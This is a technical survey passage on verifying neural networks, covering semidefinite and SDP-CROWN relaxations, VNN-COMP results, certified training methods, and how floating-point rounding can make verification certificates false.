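A ReLU with input z outputs the only number h that satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition is quadratic, so linear inequalities can only approximate it. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two quantities, such as h1·x2, with a new variable and collects these variables in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any linear combination of the quantities, when computed from these variables, is nonnegative.

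In the running example, write s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Adding the equations h1² = h1·z1 and h2² = h2·z2 and completing the squares gives

(s − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

So s ≤ x1 + √2, and y1 ≤ 2 + √2, about 3.41. The standard semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound here, which is below the triangle's 4 but still above 3.

The doubly non-negative relaxation adds one of the missing constraints, that products of nonnegative quantities must be nonnegative. Zhang and colleagues solve this relaxation with their (DNN)² method, and they cite earlier experiments in which omitting the constraint led to relative errors between a hundred and ten thousand. An exact formulation of the same kind also exists, but solving it is NP-hard.

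The matrix has a row for every neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. General solvers become impractical beyond roughly 10,000 neurons, according to Chiu and colleagues. (DNN)² replaces the large matrix with the product of a thin one and its transpose, and its running time grew about linearly in the experiments. But the smaller problem isn't convex, and a solution that is only locally optimal doesn't give a valid bound. The method therefore searches for a separate certificate that the solution is globally optimal, a check that a dual bound doesn't need.

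### Perturbations in an l-2 ball

Semidefinite methods help most with l-2 balls, which boxes fit badly. The smallest box around a ball of radius r in n dimensions has a corner at (r, r, …, r), which is √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. For an ellipsoid with unequal axes, this factor is the l-2 norm of the axis lengths divided by the longest one, so it is smaller when a few axes are much longer than the rest.

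Suppose the inputs of the running example fill the disc of radius 1. Then z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2, so the pre-activations fill a disc of radius √2. The triangle relaxation uses only the range of each pre-activation, [−√2, √2]. Its upper lines give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2, so y1 ≤ 3.41, although the true maximum is 3.

SDP-CROWN keeps the constraint that the pre-activations lie in the disc. A ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2, and on this disc |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. Therefore h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and y1 ≤ 3, which is exact. The line has the same slope as before, but its constant term drops from √2 to 1. The improvement grows with the width of the layer. For n neurons whose pre-activations fill a ball of radius 1 around zero, the constant falls from n/2 to √n/2, or from 5,000 to 50 when n is 10,000. SDP-CROWN obtains the constant from a semidefinite relaxation with one additional multiplier for the ball,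 so it can use the new line in ordinary bound propagation without solving a large matrix problem.

The method gives loose bounds when a layer stretches the ball unevenly. It encloses each layer's pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, but a weight matrix usually maps the ball to a tilted ellipsoid. For example, let z1 = x1 and z2 = x1 + 0.1·x2 on the unit disc. Then z1 and z2 never differ by more than 0.1, but the enclosing ellipse allows a difference of about 2.

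The affine-image version that Chiu and colleagues published in November 2026 also keeps the tilted image of the previous layer's ellipsoid. An exact treatment would need a large matrix constraint at every step. They replace it with a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the other entries in its row, which is much easier to check. They also let the slopes of the linear bounds vary freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. The table breaks down the method's gains of 17 to 57.5 percentage points on five networks trained without limits on their Lipschitz constants:

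| Network and l-2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Same, with branch and bound | Limit set by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| Digits, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
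| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Adding cutting planes to β-CROWN gained only one point on each network. Changing the shape of the relaxed set gained far more, and branch and bound then added as much as 17.5 points. On the photographs, the best method still leaves 11 to 14.5% of images undecided. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, where the original SDP-CROWN already did well, the improvement was 2 to 11.5 points.

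### Where verifiers stand

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common problems and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer, either a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong one costs 150. On each benchmark the best tool's total counts as 100, and the final score is the sum over benchmarks. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools. The top four were:

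| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems solved | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 1,639 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, with 1,567 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. Kaulen and colleagues list only seven tools and 16 main benchmarks for that year. The two sets of benchmarks differ, so the scores don't measure progress directly, but the leader's advantage shrank from 8.5% of the maximum to under 3%.

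Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the new runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimized slopes with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors.

Another new entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the methods beyond the triangle contribute. It searches for counterexamples with PGD attacks, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting or cuts. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and several benchmarks leave out problems that CROWN solves easily.

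The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| CORA image classifiers, short time limits | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 152 | 152 |
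| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| Networks with certified training | not listed | 60 | 38 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |

Katz and colleagues introduced the collision-avoidance problems with Reluplex, when some took days to solve and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The VGG-16 network is thousands of times larger, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which can leave few neurons unstable.

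The vision transformers are small but contain operations other than ReLU, including products of two varying quantities, which need their own relaxations. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof there.

α,β-CROWN left 209 problems on the main track unsolved, and the last five benchmarks in the table account for 190 of them. The problems from certified training were hard by design. Their proposer chose 18 of the 60 because α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds. All six networks in that benchmark came from training methods meant to make proofs easier, but the best tool still left more than a third of the selected problems open.

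## Training networks on the bounds

The dual bounds certify few images, or none, on most normally trained networks. Wong and Kolter therefore trained the network so that its bounds would certify more images. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the loss depends on the guaranteed bounds instead of the outputs at the clean input, ordinary training software will improve the bounds.

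### The robust loss

Training on the bounds requires them to have usable derivatives with respect to the weights. The dual objective J consists of matrix products, absolute values, maxima and the slopes u/(u − l), and the hidden-layer bounds l and u come from the same operations in earlier layers. With the slopes set to u/(u − l), J is continuous, though it has kinks. As l rises to 0, the slope approaches 1, the multiplier for a neuron that is always on. As u falls to 0, the slope approaches 0, the multiplier for a neuron that is always off. Standard software can therefore differentiate the whole calculation, including the hidden-layer bounds.

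We can illustrate such training by multiplying the second hidden neuron's weights in the running example by a number s, so that z2 = s(x1 − x2). Its pre-activation then ranges over [−2s, 2s], the slope stays at 1/2, and the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2s. At s = 1 the bound is −1 and its derivative is −2, so a gradient step to raise the bound shrinks s. Once s falls below 1/2, the bound is positive and the network is certified.

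But the true minimum margin is 1 for every s ≥ 0, so the training weakens a neuron that could not have caused a misclassification. At the input (1, −1), reducing s from 1 to 0.4 lowers the true margin from 5 to 2.6. Because the relaxation is loose, training on its bounds changes weights even where the network was already robust, which is one reason certified networks tend to be less accurate.

The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy,

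log(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − y*)),

where y* is the output for the correct class and the sum runs over the rival classes i. It depends only on the differences between outputs, and it rises when any rival gains on the correct class. Wong and Kolter use these two properties to bound the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Write Jᵢ for the dual bound on the margin y* − yᵢ. Then yᵢ − y* is at most −Jᵢ for every allowed input, and substituting this for each rival gives

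worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−Jᵢ)).

This is their Theorem 2, and they call the right-hand side the robust loss. It can exceed the true worst case even if every Jᵢ is exact, because the margins over different rivals may be smallest at different inputs. In the running example there is only one rival, so all the error comes from J. The fixed slope gives J = −1 and a robust loss of 1.31, while the true worst-case loss is 0.31.

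Training minimizes the robust loss summed over the training images. A low loss on those images does not guarantee robustness on a new one, so the bounds must be computed again for each new image. Its correct label is unknown, but the verifier can compute lower bounds on the margins of the predicted class instead. If these bounds are all positive, every input within the ball gets the same prediction, so the image cannot be an altered version of one that the network would have classified correctly as something else. The test therefore flags every such attack, but it also flags some unaltered images.

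### The first results

Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, from the data set MNIST, at an l-infinity radius of 0.1:

| Training | Test error | Error under a PGD attack | Guaranteed upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The second network's true worst-case error thus lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. The only comparable guarantee at the time, from a semidefinite relaxation of a smaller network, was 35%. On pictures of clothing, training on the bound raised the test error much more, from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the bound on the worst-case error was 34.53%.

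The training took about five hours on one graphics processor and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. It also failed to converge from some random starting weights. Starting with a radius of 0.05 and raising it to 0.1 over the first half of training fixed every such case Wong and Kolter saw. Many of the trained network's convolution weights ended up at zero, which they attribute to the term −ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ in J. This term lowers the bound in proportion to each pixel's influence on the margin, so training removes influence the classifier doesn't need.

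### Penalizing the size of the output set

Instead of replacing the ordinary loss, Wang and colleagues add a penalty to it. For each training image they minimize

ordinary loss + λS,

where S is the volume of the dual output box and λ = 10⁻⁶, a value they chose after several training runs. The penalty doesn't use the image's label. It pulls in the outputs around every image, including images far from a decision boundary, whereas the robust loss has almost no gradient once an image's margin bounds are large.

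λ is tiny because S varies over many orders of magnitude. For the ordinary network, with an average volume of 4.58 × 10¹² on test images, the penalty would be about 4.6 million, against a cross-entropy of 0.033. For the network trained with the penalty, the volume was 5.53 × 10³ and the penalty 0.006, less than a tenth of that network's cross-entropy. The penalty therefore dominates the loss while the box is large and contributes little once it is small. A different number of classes would change S by orders of magnitude, so λ would need tuning again.

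Wang and colleagues ran two comparisons on MNIST. The larger network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the smaller has one of each. Each pixel may change by 5% of its range in the data.

| Network | Training | Test error | Images not proved robust | Bound on the worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Ordinary | 0.92% | 96.55% | 12.12 |
| Larger | Spectral penalty | 0.95% | 97.53% | 10.31 |
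| Larger | Jacobian penalty | 2.74% | 71.73% | 2.34 |
| Larger | Box volume penalty | 2.26% | 12.62% | 0.41 |
| Smaller | Ordinary | 2.38% | 91.23% | 6.11 |
| Smaller | Robust loss | 7.3% | 14.54% | 0.51 |
| Smaller | Box volume penalty | 3.25% | 24.5% | 0.79 |

The volume penalty does far better than the other two penalties, neither of which trains on the dual bounds. Compared with the robust loss, it lowers the share of certified images by about ten percentage points and raises ordinary accuracy by four. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

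The smaller network may also understate how well the robust loss can perform. Wong and Kolter's digit classifier had a test error of 1.80% at a larger radius, but it was a bigger network trained with the Adam optimizer, while this comparison used plain gradient descent. In Wang and colleagues' results, the network misclassified 8.02% of the training images, a slightly higher error rate than on the test images. This suggests that the network was too constrained to fit the data, although Wang and colleagues suspect that the robust loss overfits the training images.

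Lukas Koller, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich also penalize the size of the output set, but they use zonotopes instead of boxes. They call this method set-based training. Their verifier, CORA, can train networks by passing batches of zonotopes through them on a graphics processor, as Kaulen and colleagues note in the report on the 2025 verification competition.

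### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Wong and Kolter's bounds are usually much tighter than interval bounds on a normally trained network, so they ought to be the better choice for training too. Several groups found the opposite. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same small digit classifier with five kinds of bounds at a radius of 0.3, and used the same bounds afterwards to certify it:

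| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Continuous in the weights | Low sensitivity | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN on top of interval bounds | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

The tightness score comes from a single normally trained network. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of certified images against the radius, so a higher score means tighter bounds. hBox keeps exact linear relations through stable neurons and uses a plain range for each unstable one. Interval bounds came first in five of six combinations of data set and network.

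For any given weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image that a looser one does. The best weights for the tighter relaxation therefore certify at least as many images. When training with the tighter relaxation certifies fewer, gradient descent must be failing to find those weights. Jovanović and colleagues trace this failure to two properties of the loss.

One of these is continuity. Consider a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and the output max(0, x + w) + 1, where w is a weight that training can change. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of the output is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that. CROWN picks its lower slope by comparing −l with u, which here depends on the sign of w. If w ≤ 0, it uses slope 0 and the bound is 1. If w > 0, it uses slope 1 and the bound is w. At w = 0.01 the bound is 0.01 and its gradient points toward larger w, even though lowering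 w to 0 would raise the bound to 1. In a real network this can happen at every unstable neuron, and the jumps accumulate from layer to layer.

Wong and Kolter's slope avoids the jump. In the same example it gives the lower bound (1 + w²)/2, which dips smoothly to 0.5 at w = 0. But this bound is curved where the interval bound is flat, and the curves become far more complicated in deeper networks. Jovanović and colleagues call this complexity sensitivity. They study it by shifting all the first-layer weights by an amount δ along the gradient and examining the output bounds as functions of δ. Interval bounds stay piecewise linear at any depth. With Wong and Kolter's relaxation, each slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of functions of δ, and later layers multiply and add these ratios. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the result is a ratio of polynomials with a worst-case limit of 60,000 on its degree.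 Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

These explanations rest partly on which relaxations happen to do badly, so Jovanović and colleagues also deliberately worsened interval bounds. They widened every range by a fixed amount, then made versions that were strictly tighter than the widened bounds but jumped as the weights changed. At one setting, a network trained with the widened bounds had 80.0% of images certified. A version with a few jumps reached 81.8%, and the version with the most jumps reached only 57.0%, with large differences between runs. The extra tightness therefore helped more than a few jumps hurt, but many jumps made the results much worse. Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations mostly improved one property while worsening another, and no repaired version beat interval bounds.

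Changing the optimization works better. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths each jump in the loss into a continuous slope and makes local minima shallower. For a small convolutional network, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum vanished too.

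In one comparison, training with ordinary gradients gave a certified accuracy of 91.23% with interval bounds and 90.04% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN. With smoothed gradients, interval bounds gave 90.46% and DeepPoly gave 91.88%. The tighter relaxation can therefore give higher certified accuracy, but here it was only 0.65 percentage points above the best interval result, and the averaging used to smooth the gradients took extra computation.

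### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Interval bounds widen at every layer, and training on them limits this widening by restricting the network to small weights and simple behavior. Training on PGD attacks instead replaces each image with the most damaging perturbation the attack can find, so it minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks are accurate and hard to attack, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them.

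The true worst-case loss lies between the loss under attack and the interval loss, and recent methods aim for the space between. MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average,

(1 − t)·(loss under attack) + t·(interval loss),

with t between 0 and 1. A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead and then computes the loss. SABR, from 2023, runs an attack and computes interval bounds only for a small box around the input it finds, shifting the box where necessary to keep it inside the allowed ball.

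Suppose the aim in the running example is to keep y1 low. Its true maximum is 3, which an attack finds at (1, −1), while interval bounds over the whole square give 5. SABR with a box of radius 0.1 centers the box at (0.9, −0.9). Within this box, z1 is at most 0.2 and z2 at most 2, so the interval bound on y1 is 3.2. A weighted average of the attack's 3 and the whole square's interval bound of 5, with weight t = 0.1 on the 5, also gives 3.2.

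Neither number is a guaranteed bound in general, since the attack may miss the worst input. This doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the full ball. The small share of interval loss is meant to keep the network simple enough for branch and bound to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, stresses that a good loss should continuously cover the whole range between the two extremes, a property called expressivity.

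De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher network, which has the same design as the student network but is trained only on attacks. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer while also minimizing the CC-IBP loss. On small color photographs at a radius of 2/255, a verifier could certify the teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 test images and the student on 64.4%. Over six runs, the student averaged 81.59% accuracy on clean images and 64.43% certified accuracy, compared with 79.83% and 63.51% for a network trained with CC-IBP alone.

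AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead gives the student the attacked image and trains it to match the class probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean one. The method adds the interval loss separately, with a small weight. When Melis and colleagues lowered this weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on one data set, accuracy on clean and attacked images kept rising. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once the weight was too small to keep the network verifiable.

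### Certified accuracy in 2026

The standard tests for color images are two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and TinyImageNet, with 200. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean images, then certified accuracy, in percent. The figures for interval bounds, SABR and MTL-IBP come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that reimplemented and retuned the older methods. Melis and colleagues list them alongside the figures for newer methods.

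| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | TinyImageNet, radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
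| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

In every column, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks, but it leads CC-Dist by less than half a percentage point. The margin of error in De Palma's repeated runs at 8/255 is about that large, so it is unclear which of the two has the higher certified accuracy. CC-Dist is clearly more accurate on clean images.

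AD-CERT's students have lower clean accuracy than their teachers, which have the same architecture but no certificates. The gap is 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 points at 8/255 and 6.7 points on TinyImageNet. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, the gap is only 0.2 points, and certified accuracy is 98.53%. At most 1.47% of those images are open to attack, compared with Wong and Kolter's 5.82% in 2018, although better verifiers account for part of the improvement.

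Certified training remains far from practical use on harder data sets. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist averaged 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255.

At 8/255 (the middle column), the best ReLU network certifies only about half a percentage point more than plain interval training. SortNet does better with an architecture that can't increase the largest coordinate difference between two inputs, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at this radius.

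Even the modest gains may be partly due to tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one setting of each can mislead. They automatically searched 300 settings per benchmark for each method's best trade-offs. Older methods performed better than in their published results. At 8/255, plain interval training was among the best choices for prioritizing clean accuracy.

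On TinyImageNet, retuning improved both of MTL-IBP's accuracies by about 2%. If these are percentage points added to the 27.73% in the table, its certified accuracy is close to 30%, higher than AD-CERT's. SABR reached similar results, with better accuracy on clean images.

Researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images instead, every method's trade-offs got worse, so published accuracies probably overstate how accurate these networks would be on new images.

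## What rounding error does to the guarantee

Certified accuracy counts the images for which the computed bound is positive. The theorems behind these bounds assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. If rounding raises a computed bound above the true minimum, the certificate may be false.

### Stopping a solver early

A solver that stops early also returns an inexact answer, but any dual feasible point it returns still gives a valid lower bound on the primal minimum, by weak duality. A feasible primal point gives an upper bound on that minimum.

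In the running example, the margin at the input (0, 0) is 1, but a primal solver that stops at (1, 0), where h2 = 1, returns a margin of 3. The primal value is a valid lower bound only once the solver has reached the optimum, and confirming that requires a dual bound.

The dual argument still assumes that the point is exactly feasible and that the computer evaluates its value exactly.

### How rounding makes a bound false

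Single-precision numbers have 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits, and double-precision numbers have 53, or about sixteen. Near 1,000, neighboring single-precision numbers are roughly 0.00006 apart.

Suppose the dual objective J is a sum that starts with 1,000, followed by ten terms of −0.00002 and a final term of −999.9999. The exact total is −0.0001, which is negative and so does not certify the input. A computer adding from left to right in single precision still has 1,000 after the ten small terms, because each is less than half the gap between adjacent single-precision numbers near 1,000 and is rounded away. It stores 999.9999 as about 999.99988, so the computed J is about 0.00012 and the input is wrongly certified. Adding the small terms together first gives about −0.00006, which has the right sign.

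Rounding can also corrupt the hidden-layer bounds l and u. If a neuron's true upper bound is 0.0000001 and the computer returns 0, the verifier treats the neuron as always off. The neuron can still output up to 0.0000001, which a later weight of ten million would scale up to 1.

Linear-programming solvers add another error because they accept points that violate the constraints by a tolerance, often around 10⁻⁶. Loosening the primal constraints cannot raise the minimum, but violating the dual constraints can push the reported bound past the true value. In the running example, y2 is at most h1, and the triangle's upper line limits h1 to 2. The dual should multiply the upper-line inequality by exactly 1. A multiplier of 0.999 (a much larger error than a good solver makes) gives an upper bound of 1.998 on y2, but the network outputs 2 at (1, 1).

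### Verified networks that misbehave

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false certificates from the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed each image until the verifier could barely certify it, so that the smallest margin in the ball was close to zero. Then they took a nearly misclassified input from the ball and made tiny random changes to its pixels, so that rounding error could change the network's classification.

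The experiment used 32 images from each of two data sets and ran them on five implementations of the same network, which differ in how they compute convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network misclassified an input that the verifier had ruled out. The implementation using the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise, had 32 of these failures, and the most reliable implementation had 8. The dimmed images were chosen to sit at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the experiment does not measure how often certificates fail on ordinary images.

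Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because it couldn't prove such small margins. This protection disappears if an attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one that CROWN wrongly certified. It exploits the way verifiers typically merge always-on neurons with the layers after them, since the merged weights round differently from the layer-by-layer calculation in the deployed network. The decision depended on a difference of about 10⁻⁷, which further layers could magnify into ordinary-looking scores.

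Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited a much larger error. In double precision, adding 2,020 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero. Their network contains a similar sum, which is 1 in the deployed network but 0 in the verifier's solver, where the order of the additions can differ. Three solvers gave this wrong result.

They used the sum as a hidden switch in one of Wong and Kolter's digit classifiers. When the top left pixel is brighter than 5% of the maximum, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. The verifier reported that 4.38% of the test images were open to attack, the same figure as for the original network, but the true figure was 100%.

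Randomly changing the weights by about one part in a billion defeats this trick without affecting accuracy. The changes disable the switch about half the time. When the switch still worked in the digit classifier, the verifier detected it on 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to defeat this defense.

Even when a verifier controls its own rounding errors, its proof may not apply to the deployed network. The proof describes a network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed one rounds, in an order that depends on the software and hardware. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 verification competition, the same counterexample could give different outputs on different machines, even with no attacker involved.

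A malicious designer can exploit the difference by building a network that behaves well in full precision and in most deployments but swaps its two classes in one environment. Verifiers based on bound propagation avoid the solver errors that Zombori and colleagues used, but they cannot detect this behavior if they analyze only the full-precision network.

### Rounding outward

A verifier can guard against rounding error in its own calculation by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the sum above, each small term then lowers the total by a full step of 0.00006, giving −0.00055. This lower bound is looser than the exact −0.0001, but it is valid.

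To cover the deployed network, the guarantee must also allow for that network's own rounding. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For the twelve terms above, that is about 0.0014. If the exact total were larger than this, the computed total would be positive whatever the order of addition.

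Outward rounding requires extra arithmetic and loosens the bounds. The allowance for rounding error also depends on how the deployed network computes its sums, so an allowance for ordinary sums may not cover the Winograd algorithm or a chip with lower precision. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. They also reject the shortcut of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, since the verifier's error may exceed the difference.

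Computing with exact fractions would eliminate the verifier's rounding errors but would probably be too slow for large networks. The certificate would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard found no deep-learning library that offers it.

Another option is to restrict the network to coarser numbers. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the rounding error stays below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. The verifier and the deployed network then agree, but developers have to train a different kind of network, and researchers have studied robust training for such networks much less.

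### Safe bounds from an approximate solver

The faulty bound of 1.998 on y2 is easy to repair. The multiplier of 0.999 left out 0.001·h1, and h1 is at most 2, so the missing term is at most 0.002. Adding 0.002 to the bound gives y2 ≤ 2, which is correct.

Neumaier and Shcherbina turned this idea into a general method in 2004. Suppose a linear program minimizes c·v, where each entry of Av has known lower and upper limits. Take any approximate multipliers p from a solver and compute the residual r = Aᵀp − c. Then

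c·v = p·(Av) − r·v.

The limits on Av bound the first term from below, and known ranges for the variables bound the second. Interval arithmetic, which carries a guaranteed lower and upper value through each operation, accounts for the rounding in this calculation. The bound holds however wrong the multipliers are, though a large residual makes it loose. The correction takes little time compared with solving the program, but it needs valid ranges for all the variables. A neural network verifier already has these ranges if it also computed l and u safely.

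In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in two of the 2004 formulas after their branch-and-bound software produced contradictions. On a small investment problem with a minimum of −18,000, the printed formula gave a lower bound of about −3,023, which is above the minimum and therefore invalid. The corrected formula gave −18,963. Dozens of papers had cited the original without reporting the mistake.

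*Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* adjusts the approximate dual solution until it satisfies every constraint exactly. This is faster than solving a series of linear programs in exact arithmetic.

Verifiers that add cutting planes also need safe cuts, because rounding can shift a cut slightly and make it exclude an output the network can produce. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) calls a procedure safe if its cuts are guaranteed to be valid in exact arithmetic.

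### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also find a proof with fast, imprecise arithmetic and have a much simpler program check it with exact arithmetic. This is possible because of Farkas' lemma, which states that a list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them, with nonnegative multipliers, gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

We can prove by contradiction that the margin in the running example is always positive. If some input made it zero or less, then 1 + 2·h2 ≤ 0. The relaxation also contains −h2 ≤ 0. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The certificate is the pair of multipliers 1 and 2, and anyone can check it without knowing how the verifier found them.

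Dual bounds can serve as certificates in the same way. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that confirms that g·v ≤ β follows from Av ≤ b by testing three conditions on the multipliers λ in exact fractions: λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extends Farkas certificates to verifiers that split a problem into cases. The verifier records its splits as a tree and stores a vector of multipliers at each leaf. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), the verifier builds these vectors by keeping two for each variable and updating them whenever it tightens a bound. The checker then confirms the contradiction at every leaf.

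If rounding error led the verifier to close a case wrongly, the proof check fails at that leaf and the user gets a warning. A more precise solver can then redo that case, and its proof can replace the faulty part of the proof tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that a counterexample needs no proof tree, because running the network on that input is enough to confirm it.

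The checker can have bugs too. The 2022 method treats it as trusted code because it is far simpler than a verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves the required version of Farkas' lemma in the theorem prover Imandra, so users do not have to take the checker's core step on trust.

The drawback is that the verifier must produce and store a certificate for every leaf, and a hard problem can have very many leaves. The certificates also describe the network in exact arithmetic, so they do not rule out errors that appear only in deployment.

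### Wrong answers in the competitions

Of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition, only PyRAT's description claims floating-point soundness, and only "on CPU". Its team ran it on a machine with a GPU that year, so the claim may not cover all of its results. The team's 2025 machine had no GPU.

At 150 points, each wrong answer cancels out 15 correct ones. The table shows how many wrong answers the organizers recorded on the main track, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample:

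| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
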